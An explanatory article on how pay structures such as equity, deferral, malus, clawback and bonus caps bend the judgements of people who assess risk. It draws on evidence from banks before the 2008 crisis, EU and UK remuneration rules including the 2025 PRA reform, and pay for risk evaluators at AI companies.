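# Deferred pay, clawbacks and compensation rules for people who judge risk

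## How pay can bend a judgement of risk

Banks, rating agencies, regulators and AI companies employ people to decide whether a mortgage, a bond, a trading position or the release of a new AI model is too risky to go ahead. Many of these people gain financially when it does go ahead. A loan officer may collect a commission on each loan, and a safety researcher at an AI company may own shares that a warning would devalue. Employers and lawmakers have tried to weaken this incentive in various ways. Banks in many countries must delay part of a bonus for years, and must be able to cancel it or demand it back. The European Union caps bankers' bonuses, judges draw fixed salaries, and central banks restrict what their officials may trade.

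Most of the banking rules date from the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) set out the case for them. The Forum, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, wrote that high short-term profits had led to generous bonuses "without adequate regard to the longer-term risks". It also cited surveys in which over 80 per cent of market participants believed that pay practices had helped risks build up before the crisis. Economists still dispute whether pay drove the risk-taking.

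### Risk judges and risk takers

A risk judge is someone whose job includes estimating or approving risks, such as a loan officer, an analyst who rates bonds, a risk manager at a bank, or an evaluator who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities. A risk taker commits the money or launches the product. A trader who buys $50m of bonds takes a risk, and the risk manager who limits the trader's purchases judges one. In a bank, the risk manager works in a control function, a unit such as risk management, compliance or internal audit that checks the business units.

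The same person can both judge a risk and profit from taking it. A loan officer on commission brings in borrowers and also decides whether they are sound. The chief executive of an AI company who decides whether to release a model judges its danger and stands to profit from the release. The 2024 essay *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, published on the forum LessWrong, criticises AI companies for giving nearly all staff much of their pay in shares or similar claims, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build. In the comments, one contributor took "risk evaluators" to mean mainly the leadership and the safety staff. Another preferred that no technical or policy employee hold a stake in the profits.

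Risk takers and risk control staff call for different pay. For risk takers, the Financial Stability Forum wanted pay to follow risk, so that bonuses shrink or disappear after poor results. For risk control staff, it wanted pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. It also said this pay should not be too low, because low pay attracts weaker people and undermines the staff's authority. The Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board (2009), added that banks should judge the performance of risk and compliance staff mainly by how well their own function meets its objectives.

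### The elements of pay

Fixed salary stays the same whatever the employee decides. Variable pay, most commonly an annual bonus, depends on performance or the employer's discretion. A share is part-ownership of a company, so its holder gains and loses with the company's value. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Its holder gains if the share price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. Shares and options are both called equity, and equity upside is the gain an employee makes on them if the employer's value goes up.

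Promised pay vests when it becomes the employee's own. Companies usually let shares and options vest in yearly portions, which gives people a reason to stay. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2009 that executives were typically free to sell their shares as soon as they vested, and often sold quickly. So vesting encourages people to stay for a while without making their wealth depend on how today's decisions turn out.

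### Shared gains, other people's losses

Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose what their shares are worth but can't be made to pay the company's remaining debts. Bebchuk (2009) used an example in his testimony to show how this affects a bank manager's incentives. A bank has $100 of assets, funded by $90 from depositors, $4 from the bank's bondholders and $6 from a parent company. The parent borrowed $2 of its $6 from its own bondholders and got the other $4 from its shareholders, who include the bank's manager. The shareholders get all of any gain in the value of the assets but lose at most $4 if the value falls.

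Suppose a bank with this structure bets on a coin toss that adds $10 to its assets on heads and removes $15 on tails. The bank loses $2.50 on average, but its shareholders gain $10 or lose $4, for an average gain of $3. The other $11 of the loss on tails falls on the two sets of bondholders and on the depositors, or on the government that guarantees the deposits. A manager who holds shares therefore has a reason to take a bet that destroys value, and a manager who holds options has a stronger one, because option holders don't bear even the $4 loss.

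Bebchuk (2009) separated two problems in a shorter article the same year, *Fixing Bankers' Pay*. Executives could sell their shares before a loss came to light, and so escape losses that later hit their own shareholders. They also escaped losses that fell on anyone other than shareholders, and would have done so even if they had held their shares for decades. To address the second problem, he proposed tying pay to a basket of the bank's ordinary shares, preferred shares and bonds, if possible after subtracting whatever the government had paid out to support the bank. This depends on the people who might bear the losses owning something with a market price, and people harmed by an oil spill or an AI-assisted cyberattack own no such security in the company responsible.

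Those people can sue, but they can recover only what the company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could survive a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one firm. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that several start-ups probably could not. Trout works for a firm that insures AI risks, and the company figures date from mid-2025. The largest developers have grown much bigger since then, so they could survive a larger liability, but a large enough one could still exceed their assets. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), told prospective investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry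 might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The prospect of bankruptcy can, however, make precaution cheaper for a financially weak company, because money it spends on safety might otherwise have gone to its creditors or victims. Trout, following the legal economist Steven Shavell, notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it is small for unlikely catastrophes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the result for companies that deploy AI systems, whose spending on checking those systems falls towards the minimum as their liability approaches zero.

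### A worked example

The same asymmetry reaches down to individual employees. Suppose a risk judge holds $2m of shares in the company and must approve or refuse a new product. Approval raises the value of the shares by 20 per cent with a probability of 0.95 and halves it with a probability of 0.05. A failure also leaves outsiders with $10bn of losses that the company does not make good. Refusal changes nothing. The approver's expected gain is

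0.95 × $0.4m − 0.05 × $1.0m = $0.38m − $0.05m = $0.33m.

The outsiders' expected loss is 0.05 × $10bn, or $500m, and the approver's calculation includes none of it. The table compares the same decision under other kinds of pay. The option figures include only the payout from options to buy shares at today's price.

| What the approver holds | Product succeeds | Product fails | Expected gain at a 5% chance of failure | Approval pays if the chance of failure is below |
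|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary only | 0 | 0 | 0 | no effect either way |
| $2m of shares, halved by a failure | +$0.4m | −$1.0m | $0.33m | 29% |
| $2m of shares, wiped out by a failure | +$0.4m | −$2.0m | $0.28m | 17% |
| Options on $2m of shares | +$0.4m | 0 | $0.38m | 100% |

The last column shows how much pay can distort the decision. An approver with $2m of shares profits from approving the product even when it has a one-in-four chance of causing the disaster.

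Approval may still be the right choice. Shareholders as a group gain 16.5 per cent on average. In a company worth $1bn that is $165m, well short of the outsiders' expected loss of $500m, so approval does more harm than good overall unless customers benefit a great deal. In a company worth $3bn the two sums roughly balance, and in one worth $100bn the shareholders' expected gain is more than thirty times the outsiders' expected loss. The approver's own $0.33m is the same in every case, and would be the same if the outside harm were $10m or $10 trillion, so holding shares gives the approver a reason to care about the company's value but no information about whether the gain outweighs the harm to others.

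### Shading, motivated reasoning and selection

Pay can affect a judgement of risk in at least three ways. In deliberate shading, the judge believes the product is dangerous but reports that it is safe. In motivated reasoning, the judge sincerely reaches the conclusion that pays better. In selection, pay changes nobody's mind, but the people who take or keep the job are those who already think the risk is low.

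In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) distinguished conscious corruption from unconscious bias among auditors, who are hired by the companies whose books they check. They argued that unconscious bias is far more common, and that the two "respond to different incentives". People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and for flaws in evidence that does not. The paper also imagines a gradual slide in which an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, excuses something slightly worse the next to avoid admitting the earlier mistake, and by the fourth year is helping to hide the whole history. In a later experiment, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found such bias even in private judgements for which participants had clear incentives to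 be objective.

Selection also favours leniency in auditing. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so lenient auditors tend to keep their clients. Moore and colleagues say there is only indirect evidence that this lowers the quality of audits. Pay in shares could have a similar selection effect in hiring, since people who expect a company to cause a disaster will value its shares less and may not want to work there at all.

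The effect of a penalty depends on which of these routes has bent the judgement. Suppose that the true chance of failure in the example is 20 per cent and the approver knows it. Approval is still worth $0.12m to them on average. A rule that takes away the whole $2m after a failure turns this into an expected loss of $0.08m, which gives an approver who was ready to lie for money a reason to refuse. But an approver who has honestly come to believe that the chance is 5 per cent still expects to gain $0.28m under the same rule. The penalty fails here because the approver weighs it using the estimate that pay has distorted. The penalty does not correct selection either, and may make it worse, since the people it frightens most are those who take the risk most seriously.

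Penalties may still reduce some of the bias in judgements that people sincerely believe. Moore and colleagues thought the best remedy might be an opposing interest strong enough to make professionals "painfully self-conscious" about their own work. They doubted that lawsuits could do this, because a court case is uncertain and comes years later, while a client's displeasure is immediate. They argued that accountability would have to come faster and from inside the firm.

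### Three families of device

The devices that employers and regulators use differ in which part of the approver's sum they alter.

Some pay rules change when employees receive their pay or whether they can still lose it. Deferral means paying part of a bonus in instalments over later years. A retention period bars employees from selling shares for a period after they vest. Malus cuts or cancels deferred pay that has not yet vested, and clawback makes employees return pay they have already received, though the legal definitions vary between countries. All of these rules allow time for problems to emerge before the pay is secure. They suit losses that appear in the company's results within a few years. They do less to prevent harm to outsiders, because an employee who must hold a share for five years still cannot lose more than the share is worth.

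Other devices limit the size of the reward. The main one is the bonus cap, a legal limit on variable pay as a multiple of fixed pay. Cutting the approver's holding from $2m to $200,000 would reduce the expected gain from $330,000 to $33,000, but the approver would still expect to gain by approving at any chance of failure below 29 per cent.

The remaining devices cut the link between pay and the outcome the person is judging. A pay firewall keeps a bond analyst's pay separate from the fees of the companies the analyst rates. A fixed salary does the same for a judge or a regulator, and a trading ban stops officials from owning assets whose prices their decisions can move. With no shares to protect, an approver in the first row of the table has one less motive for shading and for self-persuasion. But people on fixed salaries can still fear for their jobs if the company shrinks, and the managers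 who hire them can still prefer optimists.

Changing a risk judge's pay does not change the pay of the people who can overrule the judge. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to strict standards. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

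## Whether executives' equity pay caused bank risk-taking before 2008

A bank's chief executive can overrule its risk managers. Before the financial crisis, most chief executives of large US banks held shares and options in their bank worth far more than their annual pay. Many politicians blamed equity pay, along with cash bonuses, for the losses that followed, and the post-crisis rules on deferral and clawback are based partly on that view. The US Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, told Congress in June 2009 that pay and the incentives it created had helped make some institutions vulnerable.

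The diagnosis is that pay rewarded short-term gains even when losses came later, that this led bankers to take more risk, and that the extra risk added materially to the losses. Economists have good evidence that pay rewarded short-term gains, but they disagree about whether it changed bankers' decisions and know little about how much any change added to the crisis.

### Cash taken out before the collapse

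Two investment banks failed in 2008. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in March for a fraction of its former value, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September. The shares each chief executive still held had lost more than $900m in value since their peak in early 2007. Several commentators concluded that nobody with so much to lose could have had a reason to take excessive risks.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, tested this by adding up what each bank's top five executives had taken out since 2000, using the banks' pay disclosures and the executives' filings of share trades. The table gives the totals in millions of January 2009 dollars.

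| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while both teams of executives made large net gains. Bear Stearns had justified its 2006 bonuses by citing record earnings and a 37 per cent rise in its share price. The earnings and the price rise vanished within two years, but neither bank's contracts required anyone to repay a bonus.

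Both banks restricted sales of share awards for five years, but in practice this restrained only newcomers. An executive with ten years' service could sell a batch of older awards every year, and so had a reason to care about that year's share price. Lehman also granted options that executives could use early if the share price passed certain targets. For options granted in February 2000, with a stated wait of four and a half years, the share price passed every target within the year.

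These totals include nine years of bonuses and share awards, so they measure what the executives earned from the job as a whole, not whether risky strategies paid them better than safer ones would have. Bear Stearns's chief executive, who sold 2.7m shares up to 2007 and still held 5.7m in 2008, ended only about $28m above the value of the stake he held in 2000. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledged that the executives would have made much more had the banks survived. They also said that their figures show an incentive to take excessive risk, not that anyone acted on it.

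Evidence from other banks also suggests that pay was becoming more short-term. *CEO compensation and mortgage origination in the banking industry* cites research by Mehran and colleagues, who found that vesting schedules for top bank executives shortened between 1996 and 2007. According to *Risk Taking by Banks*, banks that lent heavily on homes had lower share returns even before the crisis, while their managers kept earning large sums under pay plans that rewarded short-term earnings.

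### Pay and the risks that banks chose

The simplest way to test whether bankers responded to their pay is to compare banks that paid differently. DeYoung, Peng and Yan did this for large US banks between 1994 and 2006, using vega, which measures how much options gain in value when the share price swings more widely. Options gain because their holders don't bear the falls. The study found that banks whose chief executives had more vega chose riskier business policies, as Luo and Song (2012) recount in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*.

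Luo and Song studied 242 listed banks from 1993 to 2011. Banks whose chief executives received or held more options took more risk, through financial innovation and riskier loans, without earning better returns. During the crisis, the effect came only from options that the executives could already exercise, which fits the idea that early access to the money drove the risk-taking.

Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, measured that access directly by comparing how much of their holdings chief executives of US financial firms were allowed by contract to sell or exercise, and how soon. Firms that let them sell or exercise more of their holdings sooner had greater exposure to subprime mortgages, meaning home loans to people with weak credit histories. These firms were also more likely to fall into financial distress, earned lower risk-adjusted returns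 in the crisis, and paid more in fines and settlements for subprime-related fraud. The settlements are the most telling result, because a sincere mistake about house prices does not by itself explain a fraud case.

None of these comparisons used randomly assigned pay. A board that wants its bank to grow quickly in mortgages may both write generous pay contracts and approve the loans. Pay and risk would then rise together even if the contracts changed no decisions.

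### Why risky firms might pay more

Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, proposed that the causation may run from risk to pay. To make a manager work hard, a firm gives the manager a stake in its results. At a firm with volatile shares the same stake is a bumpier source of wealth, so a manager who dislikes risk will demand more total pay before accepting the job. In their model the manager's expected pay is

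T = ū + c(a) + (γ/2)β²σ²,

where ū is what the manager could earn elsewhere, c(a) the cost of the effort a, γ the manager's dislike of risk, β the stake in the firm and σ² the variance of its results. If two firms offer the same stake and one has results with twice the variance, the last term is twice as large there. The riskier firm pays more even though its board has done nothing foolish and the pay has made nobody more reckless.

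They tested the idea on 2,631 yearly observations of US banks, securities dealers and insurers from 1992 to 2008. First they removed the part of top executives' pay explained by the firm's size and type of business. Bear Stearns and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, ranked near the top on the remaining pay, and Lehman and the insurer AIG also ranked high. Then they related this unexplained pay to the firm's risk in an earlier year, measured mainly by beta, which is how far a share tends to move when the whole market moves. Firms one standard deviation higher on beta had unexplained pay 0.27 standard deviations higher.

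To limit any influence of current pay, they also measured risk in the year a firm first listed its shares, often long before the pay in question, and found the same pattern. Neither pay nor risk was linked to the usual measures of executives' power over their boards. Large institutional investors, who have the most say over pay, held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms.

The result weakens any argument that infers reckless pay design from high pay at the failed firms alone. Pay design may still have encouraged risk-taking, because a firm can start out with both a risky business and a pay system that sustains it. The result also doesn't explain Kolasinski and Yang's finding, which concerns how soon executives could sell their equity, not how much they earned.

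### Chief executives who kept their shares

The main evidence against blaming executives' incentives comes from *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010). The study compares what the chief executives of 95 US banks held in their banks at the end of 2006 with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for size, past returns and book-to-market ratio. If badly aligned incentives had caused the banks' losses, banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price should have done better, but there was no evidence that they did.

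Banks did worse when their chief executives had more money riding on the share price. The median chief executive stood to gain or lose about $500,000 for every 1 per cent change in the share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in this sum, or nearly five times as much money at stake, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no reliable link with share returns, so the result depends on measuring incentives in dollars.

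Cash bonuses and vega did not predict worse returns after controlling for the other factors. One reason may be that vega was small compared with executives' exposure to the share price. The median chief executive gained about $53,000 from a 1 per cent rise in volatility, roughly a tenth of the gain from a 1 per cent rise in the share price. Only 12 per cent of the options granted before 2007 would have been worthless if exercised at the end of 2006, and options that are well in profit behave much like shares.

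On average, the chief executives held shares worth $61.5m at the end of 2006 and had lost $31.5m of that by the end of 2008, though the median loss was only $5.1m. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares in those two years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. They concluded that the executives took risks they mistakenly thought were good for shareholders.

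Bebchuk and colleagues reply that counting from 2006 leaves out the money executives had already received. Trades before 2007 also cast some doubt on the view that the crisis took executives by surprise. Cziraki (2011), in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*, compared banks with high and low exposure to subprime loans. From mid-2006, when US house prices first fell, insiders at the high-exposure banks sold 30 per cent more equity than insiders at the others. This is compatible with the small average sales that Fahlenbrach and Stulz report, because they studied all banks together and later years.

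Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied the 14 largest US financial institutions from 2000 to 2008. *Another CEO scandal* in Maclean's, a Canadian magazine, reported their finding that executives were 30 times more likely to sell shares than to buy them. This figure deserves limited weight, because executives who receive shares every year as pay would normally sell far more often than they buy, whatever they thought of the bank's prospects.

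### Shareholders' interests in a highly leveraged bank

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result looks odd only if shareholders want a bank to be careful. Bebchuk's coin-toss example showed why they may not when most of the bank's money is borrowed, and the strength of the effect depends on how much of their own money they have put in. Suppose a bank holds $100 of assets and considers a strategy that earns an extra $1 in 19 years out of 20 and loses $25 in the other year. On average the strategy loses 30 cents a year:

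0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $25 = −$0.30.

Suppose also that shareholders have put up $7 of the $100 and lenders the rest. That is close to the average in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, where tangible equity came to 6.7 per cent of assets. Shareholders can lose only their $7, so their average result is

0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $7 = +$0.60,

and the lenders lose 90 cents on average. If the shareholders had put up $19, they would just break even, and if they had put up $25 or more they would bear the whole loss and turn the strategy down. A chief executive who faithfully served the shareholders would therefore adopt the strategy at the thinly funded bank and reject it at the well-funded one. Strengthening the tie between the chief executive's pay and the share price makes adoption at the thinly funded bank more likely.

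Lenders could discourage risk-taking by charging risky banks more, but insured depositors have little reason to, and other lenders may expect a rescue. Researchers cited by Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that after deregulation the link between pay and performance tightened most at US banks with less capital, and took this as a sign that deposit insurance was encouraging risk.

Other forces discourage executives from taking risks. Much of a bank's business, such as trading derivatives, depends on a high credit rating, which risky strategies endanger. A chief executive also has far more of their wealth in the bank than a typical shareholder does, and may want to protect it. These forces weaken when a bank is close to failing. Bhagat and Bolton argue that equity pay stops motivating managers to increase shareholder value as the value of the bank's equity approaches zero, which happened at the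 largest banks in 2008. They conclude that pay in shares will work only if banks raise much more of their money from shareholders. Banks with more capital at the end of 2006 did fare better in the crisis, but extra capital would protect a bank even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

### What bankers believed

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's own explanation is mistaken belief rather than bad incentives. As in the earlier example of the approver, making bankers bear more of a loss can deter those who see it coming but has little effect on those who expect none.

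Chief executives' share sales are a rough guide to their beliefs, because people keep shares for many reasons. An executive who saw a 5 per cent chance each year of the shares becoming worthless, and otherwise expected them to rise 15 per cent, would still expect a gain of about 9 per cent a year from keeping them. Keeping the shares therefore shows that the executive did not think collapse was imminent, but not that they thought the risk was small. Bebchuk and colleagues emphasise this distinction.

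In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested whether people who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling loans into bonds, knew that a crash was coming. They compared the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitisation managers, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, with those of 400 lawyers and 400 share analysts whose work had nothing to do with property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold, rented or at least avoided buying a bigger house. On average they did none of this in 2004–2006, and some groups of them added to their property holdings especially aggressively.

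These managers were risking their own money and had no bonus to gain from buying a house, so the result is good evidence that they believed in the boom. It is weaker evidence about the chief executives, who saw different information, and it doesn't show why the managers believed in the boom. The belief may have come from motivated reasoning, which laboratory experiments can test more directly. Managers who reasoned that way would also have bought bigger houses. If so, pay contributed to the risk-taking by influencing what bankers believed, rather than by leading them to gamble deliberately.

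### From individual banks to the crisis

Even if equity pay were proven to have affected individual banks, that would not show how much it added to the crisis. Comparing banks shows which did worse, but it can't show how bad the crisis would have been if every bank had paid its executives differently, because falling prices and panicking lenders hurt cautious banks too.

*Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy* (Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, 2019) comes closest to linking executives' equity pay to bank risk-taking. During the US housing boom, listed banks increased mortgage lending and loosened their standards much more than privately held banks did, and listed banks whose chief executives focused on the short term did so even more. Counties that relied more on such banks then had worse downturns. These findings link short-term pressure to harm beyond the banks, but much of that pressure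 comes from being listed, and changing executives' contracts would not remove it.

Evidence on the assets themselves gives less support to the view that pay caused the risk-taking. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and cites a study by Erel and colleagues, who found no connection between chief executives' incentives and their banks' holdings of highly rated mortgage securities. These securities caused some of the largest losses, and the people who bought them could point to the rating agencies' assurance that they were safe. But the review also cites Bennett and colleagues, who found that banks had a greater risk of extreme losses when pay depended more on short-term measures of performance. De Angelis and colleagues call the evidence on bankers' pay and bank risk mixed.

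Stulz and Bebchuk debated the question on a World Bank blog in early 2012, disagreeing partly about what counts as a poor incentive. Stulz considered pay sound if executives gained and lost with their shareholders. Bebchuk objected that a bank can hurt people other than its shareholders, and that executives who sell stock every year do not share long-term shareholders' losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is compatible with both objections, since an executive can hold a large stake, sell part of it every year and still lose millions in a crash.

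Bebchuk and colleagues think governments do not need to settle why bankers took risks before 2008 to change how they are paid. Even if optimism explains all of that risk-taking, they argue, contracts that reward excessive risk could cause the next failure. That is a good reason to remove a bad incentive where doing so has few drawbacks.

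## Deferral, malus and clawback: what they are and what the rules require

Bebchuk and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive created by bonuses that executives could keep after the profits behind them had vanished. Since 2009, regulators in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere have tried to do this with deferral, malus and clawback. The rules differ in how long banks must defer pay, and even more in what has to go wrong before a banker loses any of it.

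### One bonus over seven years

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, uses "malus" only for pay that has not yet vested and "clawback" only for pay that has, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Remuneration* (2025) sets out this distinction and explains how banks should apply the PRA's pay rules. Before vesting, the bank still holds the money, so it can keep it and leave the employee to sue. After vesting, the bank has to ask for the money back, perhaps from someone who has left and spent it, and may have to sue.

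Suppose in year 0 a bank awards a lending director a bonus of £100,000 for a batch of property loans. It pays £60,000 at once and defers £40,000, which vests in four yearly instalments. The bank can claw back any of the bonus for seven years after the award. In year 3, just after the third instalment vests, the loans start to default, and the bank finds that the director broke its lending limits to approve them.

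| Time | Received or vested, so open to clawback | Not yet vested, so open to malus |
|---|---|---|
| Award in year 0 | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Year 1 | £70,000 | £30,000 |
| Year 2 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Year 3, when the loans fail | £90,000 | £10,000 |
| Year 4 | £100,000 | 0 |
| After year 7 | 0 | 0 |

The bank can use malus to withhold only the last £10,000 and must rely on clawback for the other £90,000. If the loans had failed in year 1, it could have used malus to withhold £30,000.

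A retention period bars employees from selling shares for a set time after they vest. Suppose the bank pays the instalments in shares and sets a retention period of one year. The PRA's *Remuneration reform* (2024), which proposes dropping the retention requirement, points out that shares that have vested belong to the employee and are no longer subject to malus. But the director can't sell the shares that vested in year 3 until year 4, and so loses money if the defaults push the share price down. That loss is automatic and affects every employee with restricted shares, whoever approved the loans, whereas the bank chooses whom to subject to malus and clawback.

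If a bank defers cash but never cancels any of it, it has only paid its staff late. Deferral and malus would also fail if employees could insure themselves against losing deferred pay, so British banks must make staff promise not to do so through private hedging deals.

### The 2009 standards and the European directive

The Financial Stability Board added figures to its general principles in September 2009. Its standards called for banks to defer a substantial part of variable pay, such as 40 to 60 per cent, for senior executives and other staff whose actions materially affect the bank's risk. The share should be higher, for instance above 60 per cent, for the most senior and best-paid people. The deferral period should be at least three years, and the deferred pay should vest no faster than in equal yearly steps. As a guide, more than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments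 with a retention period.

If the bank or the employee's business line made a loss during those years, unvested pay was to be "clawed back", whether or not the employee had done anything wrong. This would now be called malus. The standards have no legal force of their own, so each country had to write them into its own rules.

Article 94 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, as amended in 2019, requires banks to defer at least 40 per cent of the variable pay of material risk takers, the employees whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. The minimum is 60 per cent for particularly large amounts. The deferral must last at least four years, or five for directors and senior managers of significant banks. At least half of variable pay must be in shares or similar instruments. The rules on deferral and payment in shares do not apply to small banks, or to staff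 whose variable pay is at most €50,000 and at most a third of their total pay. The directive's 2024 revision did not change these minimums.

All variable pay in the EU must be open to malus or clawback. Banks set their own criteria for applying them, but the criteria must cover staff who took part in, or were responsible for, conduct that caused the bank significant losses, and staff who did not meet standards of fitness and propriety. Banks must also generally cut variable pay considerably when their results are poor, and may let deferred pay vest only if their finances can sustain it. Employees who were not at fault can lose pay under either of these two rules. The directive sets no minimum length for clawback.

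### When British bankers lose pay

British rules began as a version of the EU's and are more specific about triggers. In its amended rulebook, the PRA (2025) lists three events after which a bank should cut unvested pay:

- reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error
- a material downturn in the results of the bank or the employee's business unit
- a material failure of risk management

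The downturn trigger requires no fault by anyone. A banker can lose deferred pay because a recession has hit their division.

Misbehaviour, material error or a failure of risk management triggers clawback, but a downturn does not. Once clawback is triggered, the bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount. After a failure of risk management, it must consider how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility they held. Pay stays subject to clawback for at least seven years from the award, even if the employee has left. For a senior manager, the bank can extend this period to ten years if the bank or a regulator has opened an investigation.

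The PRA expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people beyond those directly to blame for a failure. These include anyone who knew of the failure, or should have known, and did too little about it. They also include executives who set the bank's culture and strategy, and senior people in control functions who are responsible for the weakness. Since October 2025 banks must also consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain. The PRA added this rule because banks had rarely done so.

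The PRA says a bank should consider cutting traders' pay if they breach its risk limits, even if it hedges the position in time to avoid a loss. When deciding how much to take, the bank should count harm to customers, creditors and taxpayers as well as its own losses. British malus and clawback therefore reflect harm that a shareholding does not, but they cannot take more than the variable pay the person was awarded.

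An investigation can still be under way when the last instalment is due to vest, so banks should freeze all vesting for anyone being investigated for something that could lead to a cut. In the lending director's case, the bank could then still cut the last £10,000 once it had worked out what had happened.

Deferred shares can also create a conflict of interest when a banker joins a financial regulator while still waiting for shares in a bank that the regulator supervises. If other safeguards, such as stepping aside from decisions, are not enough, the PRA may allow the former employer to swap the shares for other instruments. In wholly exceptional cases, it may allow a swap for a claim to cash, which must keep the same deferral, malus and clawback terms.

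### The October 2025 reform

Britain's first deferral rules set a minimum of three years. In its 2013 report, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, said regulators should require banks to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, because bad loans and misconduct can take that long to surface. In 2015 the PRA settled on seven years for senior managers, five for risk managers and three to five for other material risk takers. It considered five to seven years roughly the length of a business cycle.

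Since 16 October 2025 the minimum has been four years for everyone. The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), which it issued jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also reduced the amount that banks must defer. A bonus of £500,000 or more used to require deferral of 60 per cent of the whole sum. Now banks must defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 and 60 per cent only of the rest. For a £1m bonus to a senior manager, the deferred part is

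0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £264,000 + £204,000 = £468,000,

compared with £600,000 before. Vesting also starts earlier. Under the old rules a well-paid senior manager received no deferred pay until the third year and the last of it in the seventh. The table assumes equal yearly instalments at the fastest pace the rules allow.

| Years after a £1m award | Still unvested, old rules | Still unvested, new rules |
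|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | 0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | 0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If a bad decision comes to light just after the third anniversary, a bank can now use malus to cut about a quarter of what it could have cut before. The difference is larger in pounds for someone who earns such a bonus every year, because the bank can cut any unvested pay, whichever year it came from. Just after each award, a senior manager with a £1m bonus every year would have had £3m unvested under the old rules, compared with £1.17m under the new ones.

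The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the cut as being from eight years to four. The eight years include the retention period of up to a year that used to follow the last instalment. The reform abolished that period for deferred shares, but a one-year retention period still applies to shares a bank hands over at the start.

The PRA also exempted more people from deferral. A banker with a salary of £500,000 and a bonus of £150,000 used to have at least £60,000 deferred for four years or more, and faced clawback for seven. Deferral no longer applies to anyone whose total pay is at most £660,000 and whose variable pay is at most 33 per cent of it. The bank can now pay this bonus at once, with a minimum clawback period of one year.

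Banks may also apply the new deferral schedule to unvested bonuses awarded under the old rules. The 2024 consultation paper had not proposed this, but some respondents asked for it. Where banks do this, the reform changes future incentives and also releases money that banks were holding against past decisions.

Banks don't have to use all of this freedom. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *UK bankers' remuneration reform* (2025) that longer deferral may still be appropriate in some cases, and that some banks may prefer to keep retention periods for consistency with their EU staff.

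### The case for four years and the case against

To choose the new minimum, the PRA measured how long bad outcomes took to come to light after the decisions behind them. In recent years, 70 per cent surfaced within four years but fewer than half within three, so the PRA refused banks' requests for a three-year minimum. Its original proposal had kept five years for senior managers and four for others, and called the distinction "crucial" to the link between seniority and accountability. A year later the PRA dropped the distinction, arguing that a single period would be simpler, and relied on clawback and the new accountability rule to keep senior managers answerable.

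The 70 per cent figure overstates how much malus can achieve, because most of the deferred pay has vested by the fourth year. More than a fifth of the outcomes surfaced in that year, yet in the fourth year after an award the senior manager in the example has only £117,000 of the original £1m left to lose. The figure also counts events regardless of their cost and cannot include failures nobody had yet discovered. However, malus can apply for longer after a decision than the deferral period alone suggests, because banks usually award bonuses early in the following year. A decision in March 2026 earns a bonus in early 2027 whose last instalment vests in early 2031, almost five years after the decision.

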